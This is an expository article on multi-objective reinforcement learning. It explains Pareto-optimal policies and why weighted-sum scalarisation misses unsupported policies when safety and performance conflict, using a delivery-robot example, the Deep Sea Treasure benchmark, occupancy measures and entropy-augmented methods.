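# Pareto frontiers and scalarisation when safety and performance conflict in decision processes

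## What does it mean for a policy to be Pareto-optimal?

Many decisions serve conflicting aims. A doctor, for example, wants a treatment that works and has few side effects. An option is Pareto-optimal, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, when no other available option is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. Usually many options are Pareto-optimal. They differ in how much of one aim they give up for another, and Pareto-optimality does not rank them.

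In artificial intelligence and operations research, the options are often policies. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes, or the probability of each action, given what it has seen. Safety and performance often conflict, since a policy that finishes a task faster may do more damage on the way.

### A decision process with several rewards

The usual model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states that the world can be in and a set of actions that the agent can take. At each step the agent sees the current state and acts. It then receives a number, the reward, and the world moves to a new state. The chance of each new state depends only on the current state and the action, not on anything earlier, which is what "Markov" means here. (Some versions hide part of the state from the agent. The definitions are easier to follow when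 the agent sees all of it.)

A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy π is its expected total of discounted rewards:

V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E averages over chance, both in the world and in the policy. With a single reward, values are ordinary numbers, so for any two policies either one is better or they tie. There is also always a best policy that never randomises and depends only on the current state. With several objectives, neither property is guaranteed.

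To model several objectives, we replace the reward at each step with a list of n rewards, one for each objective. The formula stays the same, but V(π) is now also a list, (V₁(π), …, Vₙ(π)), called the policy's value vector. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) points out that value vectors give only a partial ordering. One policy can be better on the first objective and worse on the second, in which case we can't tell from the value vectors alone which policy is better overall.

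For example, a delivery robot might have to pick one of three routes when it sets out. Each route has a performance score and a safety score, both from 0 to 10, where higher is better. The scores are expected totals for the whole trip. The (performance, safety) scores are (10, 0) for the ridge, (4, 4) for the middle road and (0, 10) for the valley.

One policy Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

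Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for every i, and Vⱼ(π) > Vⱼ(π′) for some j.

None of the three routes dominates another. Compared with the middle road, the ridge scores 6 points higher on performance and 4 lower on safety, while the valley scores 6 higher on safety and 4 lower on performance. Moving from the ridge to the valley gains 10 points of safety and loses 10 of performance. So if the robot must commit to a single route, all three choices are Pareto-optimal. The Pareto front is the set of value vectors of Pareto-optimal policies, and here it consists of all three points.

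We can add a fourth route, a badly kept path along the ridge that scores (7, 0). The ridge route dominates it, because it scores 3 points higher on performance and is equally safe. A policy is weakly Pareto-optimal when no allowed policy is strictly better on every objective. The path meets this weaker condition despite being dominated, because the ridge route only ties with it on safety and the other two routes are slower.

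### Turning the list into one number

Somebody eventually has to pick a single policy. A scalarisation is a function f that turns a value vector into one number, so that policies can compete on that number. The most common one is the weighted sum,

f(V) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ,

where each weight wᵢ says how much one unit of objective i contributes. The weights are usually positive and add up to 1. If they are all positive, a policy with the highest weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. If some are zero, it is certain only to be weakly so, as Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves. The badly kept path shows how this goes wrong: put all the weight on safety, close the middle road and the valley, and the path ties with the ridge at zero.

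Scalarisation also gives a reason to care about the front. Suppose planners know only that f rises whenever one objective improves and none gets worse. A dominated policy then scores lower than the policy that dominates it under any such f, so planners can discard it without knowing the priorities among objectives. Roijers and colleagues prefer this justification to declaring that the front is the answer, since someone who knows more about f can often discard more policies.

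### The front depends on which policies are allowed

Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin before it leaves, taking the ridge on heads and the valley on tails. Its expected scores are (5, 5), which dominate the middle road's (4, 4). The middle road is as fast and safe as before, but allowing coin tosses removes it from the Pareto front. For this reason, Grand-Clément defines Pareto optimality within a chosen class of policies, and a claim that a policy is Pareto-optimal is incomplete unless it names the class.

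Memory can have the same effect without any randomness. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example that D. J. White published in 1982, with one state and three actions whose rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Among deterministic policies without memory, always taking the third action is Pareto-optimal. With γ = 0.9, its discounted return is (10, 10). But an agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the first two, for a return of about (15.8, 14.2). Alternating gives a higher return on both objectives whenever γ is above 0.5. Below that, it does worse on the second objective because those rewards start one step late and are discounted too heavily.

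An agent that may randomise gains nothing further from memory if all objectives share the same transition probabilities. Grand-Clément also considers objectives with different transition probabilities, for instance because each comes from a different model of how the world responds to actions. In one of his examples, always taking the first action earns (1, 0), and no memoryless policy, randomised or not, dominates it. Taking the first action once and then switching to the second does dominate it, earning (1, 2).

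Which policies to allow is partly an ethical question, so mathematics alone cannot answer it. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) say designers should settle it before choosing an algorithm. Patients would probably object if a clinic picked their medicine at random. A dam policy with some chance of releasing the reservoir onto a town should be ruled out, however good its average outcome. Grand-Clément adds that practitioners may find a random choice hard to explain.

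### Why keep the objectives apart?

Roijers and colleagues describe three situations in which it is impossible, impractical or unwise to simplify the problem by choosing a scalarisation at the start and solving an ordinary problem with one reward, even if someone must choose in the end.

Sometimes planning has to happen before the weights are known. For example, a public transport system should keep both journey times and pollution low. Both objectives can be converted into money, because economists can put a price on lost working time and the operator pays for pollution with credits. But the price of credits changes every day, and replanning a complex network at each new price may take too long. It can be better to compute, once and in advance, a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible price. The operator can then look up the right policy when the price is known.

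In other cases nobody can state the weights, and people want to compare options before they choose. A new train line might speed up the network but spoil a beautiful view. Somebody could price the view, perhaps from the fall in nearby house prices, but a committee whose members disagree may find that an unnatural way to express its preferences. Drawing on decision analysis, Roijers and colleagues note that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. The robot's owners may not know how many points of performance a point of safety is worth, but still know which of three routes they want once they see the scores.

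In the remaining situation, the owners know exactly what they want, but no weighted sum expresses it. For example, a mining company may have three possible sites. Two yield one mineral each, and the third yields some of both, though less in total. The company prefers the mixed site because it has clients for both minerals, but there may be no weights under which that site scores highest. A nonlinear scalarisation can express the preference, but the scalarised value is then no longer a sum of step-by-step rewards, as standard algorithms require.

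In an example from the same survey, an agent tries to make the smaller of its two totals as large as possible. It reaches a state where one action adds (4, 4) and the other adds (0, 5). If it has collected (3, 3) so far, the first action is right, since it leads to (7, 7) rather than (3, 8). If it has collected (5, 0), the second is right, since (5, 5) has a higher minimum than (9, 4). Because the right action differs while the state is the same, a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot lead the agent to the right choice in both cases. A designer can fix this by including the past totals in the state, but the number of states may then become too large to compute with.

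Hayes and colleagues later extended the list to six situations, adding, for example, users whose preferences change over time. They also object to how designers work in practice, guessing a reward, training the agent, looking at its behaviour, and adjusting the reward until the result seems acceptable. This process tries only a few scalarisations, and it leaves engineers to make trade-offs that belong to, say, a government. It also makes behaviour harder to explain. If a robot breaks a vase, its owner can learn from a single reward only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. With separate objectives, the owner could learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point, and could dispute that trade-off. As evidence, Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of the same clutch-control task. The first used one hand-built reward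 and got acceptable results, while the second tried several scalarisations and found better policies. This is only one task, and more tuning might have closed the gap, but it illustrates the risk of stopping once a result seems acceptable.

### The view that one reward is enough

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. On this view, deliveries can involve both speed and safety, but a designer can always convert such a problem into one with a single reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) goes further and proposes that maximising reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence. It also argues that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that a solution to the general problem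 will cover special cases such as multi-objective ones. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies that the multi-objective problem is the more general one, because a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry. That is right about the formalism, but it does not follow that anyone's preferences need more than one reward.

What must be true of preferences for one reward to capture them? Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give an exact answer. They consider preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is the record of what the agent saw and did. A single reward that depends only on the latest step, with a discount that may vary from step to step, reproduces those preferences if and only if five conditions hold:

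- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. "I cannot compare them" is not an available answer.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
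- Temporal indifference: adding the same step to the front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends on that step alone.

Someone who cares about safety might reject several of these axioms. A person who would accept no extra risk of harm for any gain in performance violates continuity, and hard constraints can violate independence as well. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) focus on completeness, since some philosophers doubt that values such as happiness and justice share a common measure. They want designers to know what they give up when they write down a reward, and to stay open to other ways of describing goals.

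The dispute is partly about what a reward has to do. If it only has to make one chosen policy come out best, a single reward is enough for any deterministic policy without memory. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs such a reward by giving +1 when the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. A robot with that reward will take the middle road if its owners picked that road. But they have to pick it before they can write the reward, which then treats the ridge and the valley as equally bad.

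Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just the best one, because training in a complicated environment rarely reaches the best policy. They prove that, under this requirement, a single reward can replace a multi-objective rule only if the rule ranks policies as some weighted sum does. For example, suppose the robot's owners rank policies by the lower of the two expected scores. Both the ridge and the valley score 0, so a single reward must give them, and a coin toss between them, the same value. But the toss has expected scores of (5, 5), so the owners rank it above both.

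A defender of the single reward can answer that the owners are mistaken, because after the coin toss the robot is on either the ridge or the valley route, and the owners called those the two worst. This is a serious reply, and it relies on the independence condition. It doesn't settle whether the owners should care about averages over many trips or about each trip.

Even if the defender is right, the reply applies only to preferences that no weighted sum expresses. Bowling and colleagues prove that a suitable reward exists for anyone whose preferences meet the five conditions, and they give an algorithm that constructs it from those preferences. Somebody still has to provide the preferences, which a transport operator waiting for tomorrow's price or a committee that has not yet seen its options cannot do. Silver and Sutton have since sketched a way around this, in a passage quoted in *“The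 Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A neural network would take the agent's interactions with its user and environment as input and combine many signals into one reward to suit the user's goal. The network would have to learn the scalarisation from the user, so a person would still have to decide how much performance a unit of safety is worth.

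## Why does a weighted sum miss some Pareto-optimal policies?

Once someone has decided how much performance a unit of safety is worth, they usually turn that decision into a reward with a weighted sum. This is easy to optimise, and with positive weights the result is never a dominated policy. But if the agent is not allowed to randomise, some Pareto-optimal policies are not the best for any weights, so an optimiser won't choose them however the weights are tuned.

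### Why designers like it

A weighted sum of totals equals the total of the weighted sums. With two objectives and weights w and 1 − w, Roijers and colleagues show that

wV₁(π) + (1 − w)V₂(π) = E[ x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + … ],

where xₜ is the weighted sum of the two rewards at step t. So a designer can combine the rewards at every step, as they arrive, and is left with an ordinary decision process that has one reward.

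Standard methods like dynamic programming solve such processes well. Dynamic programming computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. This relies on value being the sum of the current reward and the discounted value of whatever comes next. Other scalarisations, such as taking the smaller of the two totals, usually break that property.

The weighted problem also retains the guarantee that some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Grand-Clément notes that such policies are the easiest to implement, whereas a policy with memory may require tracking the entire history.

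### What positive weights guarantee

If every weight is positive, a policy π with the highest weighted sum of all allowed policies is Pareto-optimal among them. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove this by contradiction in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, adapting an older argument from optimisation. If some allowed policy π′ dominated π, then wᵢVᵢ(π′) would be at least wᵢVᵢ(π) for every objective i, and strictly higher for at least one, because every weight is positive. π′ would then have a higher weighted sum than π, which contradicts the choice of π.

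The proof does not depend on the decision process or the kind of policy, so it holds whether or not the agent may randomise or use memory.

The converse would be that every Pareto-optimal policy has the highest weighted sum for some weights. If that were true, a designer could find the whole front by trying enough weights. For deterministic policies it is false, and the delivery robot's three routes are enough to show it. The ridge scores (10, 0) on performance and safety, the middle road (4, 4) and the valley (0, 10). With weight w on performance and 1 − w on safety, the weighted sums are:

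- ridge: 10w
- middle road: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4
- valley: 10(1 − w)

Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the better of the ridge and the valley always scores at least 5. The middle road always scores 4, so a weighted sum never selects it, even though it is Pareto-optimal. A Pareto-optimal policy that is not the best for any weights is called unsupported.

Suppose that road repairs raise the middle road to (5.5, 5.5). Its weighted sum is then 5.5 whatever the weights. The ridge scores less than that when w is below 0.55, and the valley scores less when w is above 0.45, so the middle road scores highest when w is between 0.45 and 0.55. It was already Pareto-optimal before the repairs, but they changed its position relative to the other two routes.

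An unsupported policy can come very close to maximising a weighted sum. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, three of the available actions are Pareto-optimal, with rewards (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.65, 0.3). At equal weights, the first two score 0.5 and the third scores 0.475. The gap is larger at any other weights, so an optimiser that maximises the weighted sum exactly will never pick the third action.

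### The geometry of a dent

We can plot each policy as a point, with performance on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. To maximise the weighted sum, we slide the line up and to the right, keeping its slope fixed. The last policy it touches is the best one for those weights.

With equal weights, the line passes the middle road at (4, 4) while the ridge and the valley are both still ahead. More weight on performance makes the line steeper, so it touches the ridge last, while more weight on safety makes it flatter, so it touches the valley last. The middle road lies behind the straight segment joining the other two points, so a line moving outward always passes it before it has passed both of them. If the middle road were at (5.5, 5.5), it would lie beyond the segment, and some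 lines would touch it last. The same argument holds for three objectives, with a plane in place of the line.

Dents in the Pareto front matter whenever designers rule out randomised policies, as a clinic or dam operator might. The front may still have dents even if deterministic policies can use memory, as Röpke, Reymond and colleagues point out in *Divide and Conquer* (2025).

### Deep Sea Treasure

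Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008) that scalarisation is fundamentally limited as a way to find Pareto-optimal policies, and that learning systems should produce a set of policies that approximates the front. In 2011 Vamplew and others published Deep Sea Treasure, which became a standard test.

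*A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem's rules. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid, 10 squares wide and 11 deep, and moves one square at a time. Each step subtracts one point from the time objective. The trip ends when the submarine reaches one of ten treasures, and the more valuable ones are farther away. Nothing is random. The conflict between treasure and time has the same form as the one between performance and safety, because a submarine that goes farther scores higher on treasure but lower on time.

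The Pareto front consists of the shortest route to each treasure, so it has ten points. The last column of the table shows each trip's additional treasure divided by its additional steps, both relative to the shortest trip.

| Treasure | Steps | Extra treasure per extra step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 9 | 1.88 |
| 24 | 13 | 1.92 |
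| 50 | 14 | 3.77 |
| 74 | 17 | 4.56 |
| 124 | 19 | 6.83 |

The weights determine how many units of treasure the weighted sum subtracts for each step. If it subtracts more than 6.83, none of the longer trips gains enough treasure to offset its extra steps, so the submarine should take the nearest treasure. If it subtracts less than 6.83, the longest trip is best, because it gains the most treasure per extra step and also has the most extra steps. At exactly 6.83, the shortest and longest trips tie, and every other trip scores lower. Weights can therefore select only two of the ten policies, and the other eight are unsupported.

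Some of those eight look attractive next to their neighbours. One more step doubles the treasure from 8 to 16, and roughly doubles it from 24 to 50. But a weighted sum finds a policy only if, for some weights, it beats all the others and not just its neighbours. Cassimon and colleagues report that only three of the ten points form local concavities because they are describing the shape of the front near each point, rather than how many policies a weighted sum can find.

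Experiments agree with the calculation. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained agents with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. They tried 11 pairs of weights in steps of 0.1, with 400,000 training steps for each pair, and repeated the experiment ten times. The agents ended at either the nearest treasure or the farthest one. The discount factor of 0.9 changes the numbers from those in the table but leaves the pattern the same. The longest trip earns about 2.3 units of discounted treasure per extra discounted step, and no intermediate trip earns more than about 1.75.

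(Discounting also takes one policy off the front. The treasure of 24 is worth 6.78 after discounting, while the treasure of 16 is worth 6.89 and takes four fewer steps. That leaves nine Pareto-optimal policies, although the paper counts ten.)

Shah and Jeewa also saw agents find intermediate solutions during training and then lose them. They suggest that scalarisation may be biased towards certain regions of the front. For the weighted sum on this task, the geometry is enough to explain this. An agent may pass through an intermediate policy while learning, but another policy always scores higher under its weights, so further improvement should move the agent away from the intermediate one.

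Hypervolume, a common summary measure, changes little as a result of this loss. It is the size of the region that a set of policies dominates, down to a chosen reference point. In this experiment the full front scored 801.84 and the two extremes alone scored 777.66, which is 97% of the maximum. Someone who looked only at hypervolume could conclude that the weighted sum had almost solved the problem.

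More sophisticated learning algorithms do not help if they rely on weights. In *gTLO* (2022), neural-network methods that used a weighted sum also found only the two extremes, as did neural-network methods used as a baseline in *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022). Röpke and colleagues tested two recent algorithms that search for the best policy at every weight. Both missed parts of the Deep Sea Treasure front, even though the researchers counted every undominated policy the algorithms came across during training. On Minecart, which was designed to have a front without dents, the same two algorithms came closer to the full front than any competitor.

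Results depend heavily on the shape of the front, and papers that report results on "Deep Sea Treasure" don't all use the same front. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a variant in which the nearest treasure is worth 0.7, the second 8.2 and the farthest 23.7. Each additional step tends to earn less than the one before, so the front bulges outward and a weighted sum can in principle find all ten policies. *gTLO* points out that several earlier papers tested linear methods only on variants like this, and that on the original those methods would reach only the two extremes of the front.

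Even without dents, a designer can miss policies by trying too few weights. In the easier variant, the fourth treasure, worth 14.0, is the best choice only when the penalty per step is between 1.1 and 1.25 units of treasure. The weight on treasure is then between about 0.44 and 0.48, so a designer who tries 0.4 and then 0.5 skips it. Weights in steps of 0.1 find only six or seven of the ten policies. A finer search would find the rest, but it would not find policies in a dent. In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020), which used treasure values from a later version of the task, weighting found eight of the ten points.

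The full front is rarely known in realistic problems, so it is hard to say how many policies are unsupported. Cassimon and colleagues built a harder version of Deep Sea Treasure, in which the submarine accelerates and fuel use is a third objective. An exhaustive search found 25 useful Pareto-optimal solutions, 9 of which no weighted sum can reach. That is a much smaller share than eight in ten, but it comes from a single artificial task.

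### The policies that weights can find

Roijers and colleagues use the term "convex hull" for the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights. In geometry, the convex hull of some points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, but here the term covers only the part of that shape's edge that is best for some weights. For the delivery robot, the convex hull consists of the ridge and the valley, while the Pareto front also includes the middle road.

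The convex hull can contain redundant policies, because several may tie for best under the same weights. A convex coverage set is a subset of the hull that contains at least one best policy for every choice of weights. There may be several such sets, and a smaller one is more useful.

The convex hull and a convex coverage set can differ a great deal. In the earlier example, an agent with one state can earn (3, 0) or (0, 3) at each step, with a discount factor of 0.9. Always taking the first action returns (30, 0), and always taking the second returns (0, 30). If the agent has memory, it can divide its steps between the actions in infinitely many ways, and the two returns always add up to 30. At equal weights, all these policies get the highest possible score, 15, so they are all in the convex hull. But the two policies that never switch are enough for a convex coverage set, because one or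 the other is optimal at any weights. Alternating between the actions returns about (15.8, 14.2) and is supported, but an algorithm that keeps one policy for each choice of weights may still omit it.

Whether a convex coverage set is enough depends on what people want. A transport operator who buys pollution credits at the market price has a weighted sum to maximise. At every possible price, some policy in the coverage set is at least as good as any unsupported one, so the operator loses nothing. But if the robot's owners cannot accept a score of zero on either objective, they would use only the middle road, which the coverage set leaves out.

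### Small changes in weight, large changes in behaviour

Designers will probably first notice the problem when a small change in weight causes a large change in behaviour. The robot takes the valley and scores (0, 10) with a weight of 0.49 on performance, but takes the ridge and scores (10, 0) with a weight of 0.51. The safety score falls from its maximum to zero, and no weight in between makes the robot compromise. Similarly, the submarine stops after one step with a weight of 0.127 on treasure, but travels for 19 steps with a weight of 0.128.

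The best weighted sum changes gradually with the weight, even where the robot's behaviour changes abruptly. The best score is 5.1 at weights of both 0.49 and 0.51, but one weight produces the safest possible robot and the other the most dangerous. A designer who monitors only the combined reward will see two equally successful training runs. Logging each objective separately would show the difference.

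Near a jump, small measurement errors matter as much as small changes in weight. Suppose the designer chooses a weight of 0.49 to get the valley, but has overestimated the ridge's performance by 5%, as 10.5 instead of 10. The ridge's weighted sum is then about 5.15 and the valley's is still 5.1, so the optimiser chooses the ridge. When the middle road scores (5.5, 5.5), the same error doesn't change the choice, because the middle road has the highest sum with or without it.

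When there are only finitely many policies, behaviour has to jump somewhere as the weights change. Dents make the jumps larger, because the optimiser skips every policy inside them. They also make the jumps hard to interpret. Owners who find the ridge too dangerous might raise the weight on safety gradually until the robot suddenly switches to the valley and scores zero on performance. They may conclude that no compromise is available. That would be correct if the ridge and the valley were the only routes, but the robot would behave the same way at every weight if the middle road existed at (4, 4), so the owners cannot tell the two situations apart by changing the weights.

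## Does allowing randomised policies remove the problem?

If the agent may randomise, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the weighted sum of the objectives for some positive weights. This holds as long as the designer judges policies by their expected totals and all objectives share the same transition probabilities. But tuning the weights still usually produces the same few deterministic policies as before, and people may object to leaving a safety decision to chance.

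### How a coin toss fills the dent

The robot's fair coin toss between the ridge and the valley has expected scores of (5, 5), so it dominates the middle road's (4, 4) and removes it from the Pareto front. Biased coins give the rest of the new front. If the coin picks the ridge with probability p, the expected scores are (10p, 10(1 − p)). As p rises from 0 to 1, this point moves along the straight segment from the valley to the ridge. The coin toss dominates the middle road whenever p is between 0.4 and 0.6.

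The new Pareto front is the whole segment. At equal weights, every point on it has a weighted sum of 5, compared with 4 for the middle road, so every Pareto-optimal policy is now supported.

This is less obvious when the agent makes many decisions. If a policy takes some action with probability x in one state and probability y in another, the policy's value can contain the product xy, as Grand-Clément shows with a small example. Averaging the action probabilities of two policies therefore doesn't generally average their values. The proof avoids this problem by describing a policy by how often it reaches each state and takes each action there.

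### The occupancy measure

The occupancy measure of a policy is a table with one entry for each state s and action a:

μ(s, a) = the sum over all steps t of γᵗ × (probability that the agent is in s and takes a at step t).

Each visit to s in which the agent takes a earns the same reward rᵢ(s, a) on objective i, so

Vᵢ(π) = the sum over all s and a of μ(s, a) rᵢ(s, a).

The products of probabilities are now hidden inside μ, and the value is linear in μ.

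Not every table is possible. The entries can't be negative, and the time that the agent spends in each state has to match the rate at which it arrives there:

total of μ(s′, a) over all actions a = (probability of starting in s′) + γ × (total over all s and a of μ(s, a) × probability that a leads from s to s′).

These conditions are also sufficient. A designer can recover a memoryless policy from any table that meets them by dividing each entry by the total for its state. If the entries for a junction are 3 for "left" and 1 for "right", the policy goes left with probability 0.75.

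Because the conditions are finitely many linear equations and inequalities, the possible tables form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. The corners are the tables of deterministic policies without memory. The average of two possible tables also meets the conditions, so some policy has that table. Since values are linear in the table, that policy's value vector is the average of the value vectors for the two original tables. The achievable value vectors therefore also form a polytope, which has no dents.

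For the robot, the table is the probability of taking each of the three routes. The achievable scores fill a triangle with the routes at its corners. The Pareto front is the edge joining the other two routes, and the middle road lies on the side of that edge nearer zero.

To show that the weights can all be positive, Grand-Clément takes any Pareto-optimal value vector V* and considers the achievable vectors that are at least as high as V* on every objective. Only V* itself qualifies, because any other would dominate it. So V* trivially has the highest total score among them. This is a linear programme, a problem with a linear goal and linear constraints. The theory of such programmes provides a price λᵢ ≥ 0 for each requirement "at least as high as V* on objective i". With those prices, V* still comes out best when the requirements are dropped and the goal becomes

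(1 + λ₁)V₁ + … + (1 + λₙ)Vₙ.

The numbers 1 + λᵢ are the weights, and they are all at least 1. (Flat sides matter here. If the achievable set were a round disc of radius 1 centred on zero, the point (1, 0) would be Pareto-optimal, but it would be best only with zero weight on the second objective.)

The argument holds only if all objectives share a single table. When each objective has its own transition probabilities, each also has its own table, and the achievable set of memoryless policies need not be convex. Allowing memory makes the set convex, but maximising the weighted sum is then NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case.

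### A long-held belief about weighted sums

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the set of values achievable by memoryless policies is convex once policies may randomise. They report that for more than a decade the field believed this set was non-convex, and they trace the belief to several papers, including one by Vamplew and colleagues in 2008. The belief was the main reason for thinking that weighted sums cannot find every Pareto-optimal policy.

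Part of the mathematics was already known. Lu and colleagues point out that Kallenberg proved in 1983 that occupancy measures form a convex set, and that Feinberg and Shwartz proved a similar result in 1995 for policies that can change over time. The belief is correct for deterministic policies, so it still explains why weighted sums fail on Deep Sea Treasure, but extending it to randomised policies was a mistake.

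Their running example has two states and two actions, here called A and B. In the first state, A earns (1, 5) and B earns (5, 1). In the second, A earns (10, 1) and B earns (5, 2). Whichever action the agent takes, it is equally likely to stay where it is or move to the other state. With γ = 0.5 and a start in the first state, a policy's value is 1.5 times its reward in the first state plus 0.5 times its reward in the second.

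| First state | Second state | Objective 1 | Objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 4 | 8.5 |
| A | A | 6.5 | 8 |
| B | B | 10 | 2.5 |
| B | A | 12.5 | 2 |

None of these four policies dominates another, but always taking B is unsupported. A randomised policy that takes A in the second state, and in the first state takes A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, has value (10.1, 4.4), which dominates the value of always taking B, (10, 2.5).

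Convexity also depends on where the agent starts. Lu and colleagues consider a policy that tosses a fair coin in both states. From the first state its value is (8.25, 5.25), and other policies improve on both numbers. But no policy improves on it from both starting states, because every change that helps from the first state does some harm from the second. If a policy counts as dominated only when another improves on it from every start, this policy is Pareto-optimal even though no weights select it. The single-start and every-start definitions converge as γ approaches 1, because the starting state matters less. With a fixed start, or a fixed probability for each start, the simple result holds.

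### Why optimisers still return the corners

Suppose the designer puts weight w on the first objective in this example. The best policy is the one worth (4, 8.5) when w is below 1/6, the one worth (6.5, 8) when w is between 1/6 and 1/2, and the one worth (12.5, 2) when w is above 1/2. All three are deterministic. A randomised policy is among the best only at w = 1/6 or w = 1/2, where two of these policies tie.

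Almost every weight selects a corner of the front, even though almost all points on the front lie between corners. Lu and colleagues give this as the reason weighted sums do badly in practice. To reach a point between corners, a designer would have to find the exact weight, and a tiny error in the weight or in an estimated value moves the optimum to a corner. Even the exact weight doesn't determine which compromise to use, since every point on the edge has the same weighted sum. Most algorithms also favour deterministic policies, so they tend to settle on a corner when there is a tie.

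If the robot's owners allowed coin tosses but went on tuning weights, they would notice little difference, because the robot would still switch abruptly from the valley to the ridge. But they could now get a compromise by training both policies and tossing a coin between them. With two objectives, this gives the whole front, because joining neighbouring corners with straight lines is enough. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) point out in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that three objectives are harder, because someone also has to work out which corners share a Pareto-optimal face, and a coin toss between two arbitrary corners may be dominated.

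### Rounding off the edges

Lu and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that the front curves. At every step, they add the same bonus to each objective, equal to α times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities. Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. It is strongly concave, meaning that a blend of two different sets of probabilities always has higher entropy than the average of their separate entropies, by a definite margin. Any other strongly concave function would work in theory, but entropy is easier to compute.

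They prove that each choice of positive weights then has exactly one best value vector, which changes gradually as the weights change. Every Pareto-optimal point of the modified problem is also best for some weights. Their algorithm, concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning (CAPQL), trains one neural network that takes the weights as an input, so a user can choose the weights after training.

In the robot example, a large bonus removes the jump but makes the robot vary its route even when that lowers its scores, and a small bonus leaves most of the jump in place. With the bonus, the best policy takes each route with a probability proportional to exp(weighted sum ÷ α). When α = 1, raising the weight on performance from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the expected scores only from about (4.4, 5.3) to (5.3, 4.4). But the robot now takes the middle road on about 15% of trips, only because the bonus rewards variety,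 and at equal weights it scores (4.8, 4.8) instead of (5, 5). When α = 0.1, it almost never takes the middle road, but the same change in weight raises its expected performance from 1.2 to 8.8.

Lu and colleagues tested CAPQL on movement tasks with four simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. The objectives were moving forward, saving effort and, for some bodies, staying upright or avoiding hard contact. CAPQL learned faster and reached higher returns than two earlier methods based on weighted sums. Its results also varied less from run to run than those of a version of one of these methods that the team had adapted to the tasks. On the hopper, raising α made learning faster and steadier, but final performance fell at α = 0.8.

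These tests provide little evidence about compromises between corners, because they scored each policy by its weighted sum at randomly chosen weights, and on that measure some corner is always at least as good as any point between corners. The weights also stayed fairly close to equal. The tests do support the claim that the bonus makes optimisation more stable, which is a standard use of entropy bonuses in problems with one reward too. The two-state example provides better evidence about these compromises. In that example, the method without a bonus fluctuated around the corners, while CAPQL with α = 0.5 learned the curved front almost perfectly.

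### Randomising in a single state

A Pareto-optimal policy may need much less randomness than an entropy bonus introduces. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that run indefinitely and whose objectives are long-run averages per step rather than discounted totals. In this setting, the occupancy measure is the share of steps the agent spends on each state-action pair. They assume that, under any memoryless policy, the process eventually settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting.

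They prove that neighbouring corners of the polytope of occupancy measures belong to deterministic policies that differ in exactly one state. A deterministic policy uses one action in each state, so its occupancy measure has zero entries for all other actions. Moving from a corner along an edge makes just one of those entries positive, so the agent uses two actions in one state and a single action in every other state. At the other end of the edge, the original action's entry in that state reaches zero, and the policy is deterministic again.

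The two-state example has the same pattern, although it is discounted. The policies worth (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2) differ only in the first state, and those worth (4, 8.5) and (6.5, 8) differ only in the second. Li and colleagues prove the corresponding result for discounted problems in general, except in cases that have probability zero if the rewards and transition probabilities are drawn at random.

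Luo and Pappas also give a formula for the coin. Suppose policies 1 and 2 differ only in one state, which policy 1 visits on a share ν₁ of steps and policy 2 on a share ν₂. To reach the point on the edge that gives weight b to policy 1 and 1 − b to policy 2, the agent should take policy 1's action in that state with probability

bν₁ ÷ (bν₁ + (1 − b)ν₂).

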